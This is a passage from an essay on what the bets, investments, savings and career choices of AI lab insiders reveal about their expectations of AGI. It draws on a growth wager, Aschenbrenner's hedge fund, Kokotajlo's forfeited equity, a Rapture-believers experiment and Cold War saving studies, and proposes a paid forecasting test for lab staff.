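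Even a large bet of this kind would be about extinction, not when AGI arrives. An insider who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks it will go well would expect to lose if they bet on extinction.

### A $300,000 bet on growth

Five people made a bet in August 2026 that is more directly about dates. They bet on whether real American GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count, and the population figure includes only humans. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out three separate wagers at odds of four to one.

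| Bets on explosive growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Moll is an economist. Albanie has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind, so at least one insider has bet a substantial sum on rapid change. The losers must pay inflation-adjusted amounts as soon as official figures determine the outcome. Nobody has put money in escrow, so each bettor relies on the others' reputations.

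Odds of four to one suggest that anyone who takes the growth side thinks it has more than a 20% chance. That is correct only if money is equally useful whichever side wins. Let v be the usefulness of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with a dollar without it. Betting on growth is worthwhile when the bettor's probability is above

1 / (1 + 4v).

If v is 1, the threshold is 20%. The threshold rises to 33% if a dollar is half as useful in a booming economy, and to 71% if it is one-tenth as useful. Someone who fears falling into a permanent underclass might set v at 2, and could sensibly take the bet with a probability of just over 11%. So people who agree about the odds of explosive growth can still disagree about whether to bet on it. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, and v could be low for him too if most of the decisions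 that matter have been made by the time he wins.

Ho is risking the most. He is probably the former OpenAI researcher of the same name who urged colleagues to sell their shares, since that researcher also doubts that AI will soon improve itself. If so, his $200,000 stake equals more than a quarter of the $700,000 in OpenAI shares he described to Roytburg, but the bet would also partly protect him against a fall in their value. Explosive growth would probably make the shares much more valuable, so he would owe the $200,000 when he could best afford it. Without such growth, he would win $50,000, which could offset part of any loss on the shares. He might therefore take the bet even if he thought the chance of explosive growth was slightly above 20%.

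Growth of 15% is also harder to reach than AGI. An employee who expects AGI in 2028 might still turn the bet down because they think building factories, changing laws and persuading customers will take until 2040. A bet Caplan made with Holden Karnofsky, who has worked at Anthropic, allows even more time. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes drastically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 could take Karnofsky's side.

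### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made far more money from a forecast than any of these bettors. OpenAI fired him when he was 22, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He then started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund had reportedly peaked at nearly $45 billion by the time he was 25, according to Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio* (2026).

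The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September (BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026)). These figures imply that it grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. An investor who joined at the start of July would need a gain of about 186% to recover the loss.

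The fund had made leveraged bets on AI shares, using borrowing or similar methods to enlarge its gains and losses. When prices fell in July, its lenders demanded more money as security. The fund nearly collapsed and sold a large part of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. Aschenbrenner has since restructured the fund and told investors that the new policy is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

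A quarterly filing shows part of what the fund still owned on 30 September. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“AI股神”Leopold旗下基金最新持仓公布* (2026), these were its main reported holdings:

| Holding | Business | Share of reported holdings |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI shares | Cloud computing for AI | 27.9% |
| Bloom Energy call options | Power generation | 24.7% |
| Nebius call options | Cloud computing for AI | 21.1% |
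| SanDisk call options | Memory and data storage | 11.6% |
| Roundhill Memory ETF call options | A fund of memory-chip companies | 8.9% |

The SharonAI shares were worth more than $440 million, which puts the total at about $1.6 billion, down from $20.2 billion three months earlier. All these holdings fell sharply over the next six weeks.

The 92% drop in reported holdings may not reflect a loss of faith in AI. The journalist David Beren (2026) warns in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the filing obscures as much as it shows. Such filings leave out private companies, which made up about 30% of the fund's portfolio after Anthropic's listing, and they value options by the shares they cover instead of by what the options are worth. The fund's total size is also hard to establish. A 65% loss would turn $45 billion into about $16 billion, but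 the peak figure may include borrowed money, and clients may have added or withdrawn funds.

Aschenbrenner has acted on his view of AI, but his fund doesn't clearly show when he expects AGI. Hedge fund managers typically charge clients a yearly fee and keep part of any profit, so they can get rich on other people's money even if their forecasts are wrong. The fund's holdings also depend on spending on computing, power and memory. An investor who expected technology companies to keep building data centres could have bought exactly the same shares, even if they thought AGI was 30 years away. Most of the reported holdings on 30 September were call options, which often expire within months.

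For the same reason, the July loss is little evidence against AGI by 2027. An investor can be right about where prices will be in two years and still go bankrupt if prices fall next month. Someone with very short timelines who has seen that happen, or nearly happen, may hold fewer AI shares than they would like.

### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo did risk his own money. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign an exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, saw the agreement and reported that it forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

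Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He later wrote that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. By the logarithmic measure, losing 85% of one's wealth is almost as bad as halving it three times, although someone who can still earn a good salary has more to live on than their savings.

OpenAI eventually backed down. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, as Getahun reported for Business Insider, and promised not to take it from people who refused to sign. That promise covered Kokotajlo, so he should have kept his stake. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from $86 billion to $1.25 trillion. If he still has his whole stake, it could be worth up to about 14 times as much, before dilution from new shares.

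He thought the money was gone when he refused, so the later promise doesn't make his decision less informative. Few people would give up most of their family's wealth for the right to make criticisms they didn't believe. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere when he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

His refusal to sign is weaker evidence about when he expected AGI. Earlier that year he had put the chance of AGI within three years at about 50%, so he saw an even chance that it would come later and his family might need the money for a long time. Short timelines did give him a reason to refuse, since warnings about AGI are useful only before it arrives. But a colleague who expected AGI in 2045 might also have refused on principle, and one who shared his timelines might have signed to keep their shares, expecting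 OpenAI to win and the shares to soar soon.

### Five dollars before the Rapture

In May 2011 four economists found a way to measure belief in the end of the world without relying on what people said. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had announced that the saved would ascend to heaven on 21 May and that everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. If he was right, money would be useless to his followers after 21 May, whether or not they were saved.

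For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited Camping's followers outside his Bible study on the two Sundays before the date. Each participant saw 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts at random. Participants who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, payable in four weeks, and the others received $5 immediately. Participants therefore could not gain by hiding their true preferences.

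Followers might have chosen the $5 because they were impatient, confused by the rules or suspicious of the researchers. To check, the economists made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Christ's return but don't set a date.

| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 29 |
| Median amount needed to wait four weeks | $500 or more | $7 |
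| Average amount, counting answers above $500 as $500 | $487 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 at once to almost anything on offer. The other would wait for $200. The median Adventist treated a dollar in four weeks as worth 5/7, or about 71 cents, today. If Camping's followers were equally patient, a person who turned down $500 saw a chance of at most

5 / (0.71 × 500) = 1.4%

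that money would still be useful. In other words, they were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The researchers told some participants that their choice had a 50% chance of counting and others that it had a 6% chance. A false belief was therefore about eight times as costly for the first group, but its members were no more willing to wait.

The samples were small, and about half the people who considered taking part declined after reading the consent form. Some of the strictest believers stayed away because the experiment seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. University ethics rules prevented larger offers, so nobody knows whether the followers would have turned down $5,000 or $5 million. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), the published version, describes the study as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to measure religious beliefs with money at stake.

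Camping's followers sincerely believed his prediction, but it was wrong. About two hours after the predicted moment passed, the moderator of their online forum proposed midnight in Jerusalem instead. When that passed too, someone suggested that they had forgotten daylight saving time. Two days later Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place. AI forecasters also move their dates, but those who attach probabilities to them allow for error, whereas Camping said there was "no longer any question". Someone who gives AGI by 2027 a 50% chance expects such forecasts to be wrong half the time.

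### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

During the Cold War, many people feared a catastrophe with no fixed date, as many lab staff do now. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989.

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war had lowered saving. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the American saving rate after the Second World War. One was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves closer to midnight when it considers the danger greater. Slemrod did not regard the results as conclusive. Many things affect a national saving rate at once, and the clock reflects how experts judge the danger, which may differ from how savers judge it.

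In a later study of individuals, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings, and they planned to save less. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Russett and colleagues (1994) used a longer record of public opinion in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings* and found that fear of war lowered saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

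None of this proves that fear caused people to save less. Someone who is pessimistic about everything may both expect a war and see little point in planning, and the adjustments can only account for differences that the surveys measured. Chow and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that it had "severe limitations" for their work on interest rates. They pointed out that people may save more if they expect to survive a disaster, because they want something to fall back on. A household that expected to live through a nuclear war might have stocked up, just as a lab employee who expects to lose their job to AI might build up cash.

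Chow and colleagues put more trust in studies of people who learned something new about how long they would live. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. Huntington's disease shortens life to around 60 years, and people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

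These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They also suggest that the effect is limited, since many people who expected an early death or a world war kept saving. An insider who fears AI and still pays into a pension is behaving much as those people did.

### How to test lab staff

Nobody appears to have given lab staff a test like the one Camping's followers took. Such a test could offer them $1,000 now or a larger sum on 1 January 2030, and make the same offer to engineers with similar pay in other industries. If the other engineers want $1,200 to wait, a lab employee who thinks there is a 60% chance that money will be useless by then should want $1,200 / 0.4, or $3,000.

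This would not work well with lab staff. Camping's followers all believed that money would lose its value on the same day, but lab staff disagree about whether it will lose its value at all. An employee who was certain of AGI by 2029 but expected money to be as useful as ever would ask for $1,200, the same as the engineers who had never thought about AGI. Staff also have savings. Someone with an index fund that grows by 5% a year could accept anything above about $1,160 in 2030 and sell $1,000 of the fund to spend now. Their answer would depend on the return they expected from the fund, whatever they believed about AGI.

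Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking about milestones that should come shortly before AGI, and paying out while money is still useful. For example, they might ask whether an AI system will complete a specified research project that takes a human team three months by the end of 2027. Each participant would choose between $10,000 if the milestone is reached and a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning $10,000. Participants who prefer the milestone bet to a 30% ticket, but prefer a 40% ticket to the milestone bet, put the milestone's probability between 30% and 40%. It doesn't matter how much they dislike risk, because the prize is the same either way. However, their shares might rise sharply if the milestone is reached, making the prize slightly less useful to them, so their answers could slightly understate the probability they assign to it.

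The researchers could ask the same people, in confidence, how much they pay into their pensions and what fraction of their shares they sold at the last opportunity. They could then compare the choices of staff who gave early dates with those of staff who gave late ones. That would replace the invented likelihood ratios used so far with measured ones.

A $1,000 prize means little to someone with millions of dollars in shares, but researchers can afford to offer more if they honour only some of the choices, as Augenblick and colleagues did. With 200 participants and a 6% chance that each choice is honoured, a $10,000 prize would cost at most about $120,000 on average. An ethics board might still object to the larger sums.

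Access is probably the bigger obstacle. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues invited to interviews did not take part, and only a minority of those who did worked at frontier companies. Staff who have seen an unreleased model may know that a milestone is close, and a lab would have good reason to forbid them from revealing that through a paid forecast. A company raising money on the promise of AGI also has little to gain from a published finding that its engineers expect it in 2040.

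A lab could run the test privately. OpenAI could do so by reviving its yearly staff vote on AGI and adding a prize for the most accurate forecasts.
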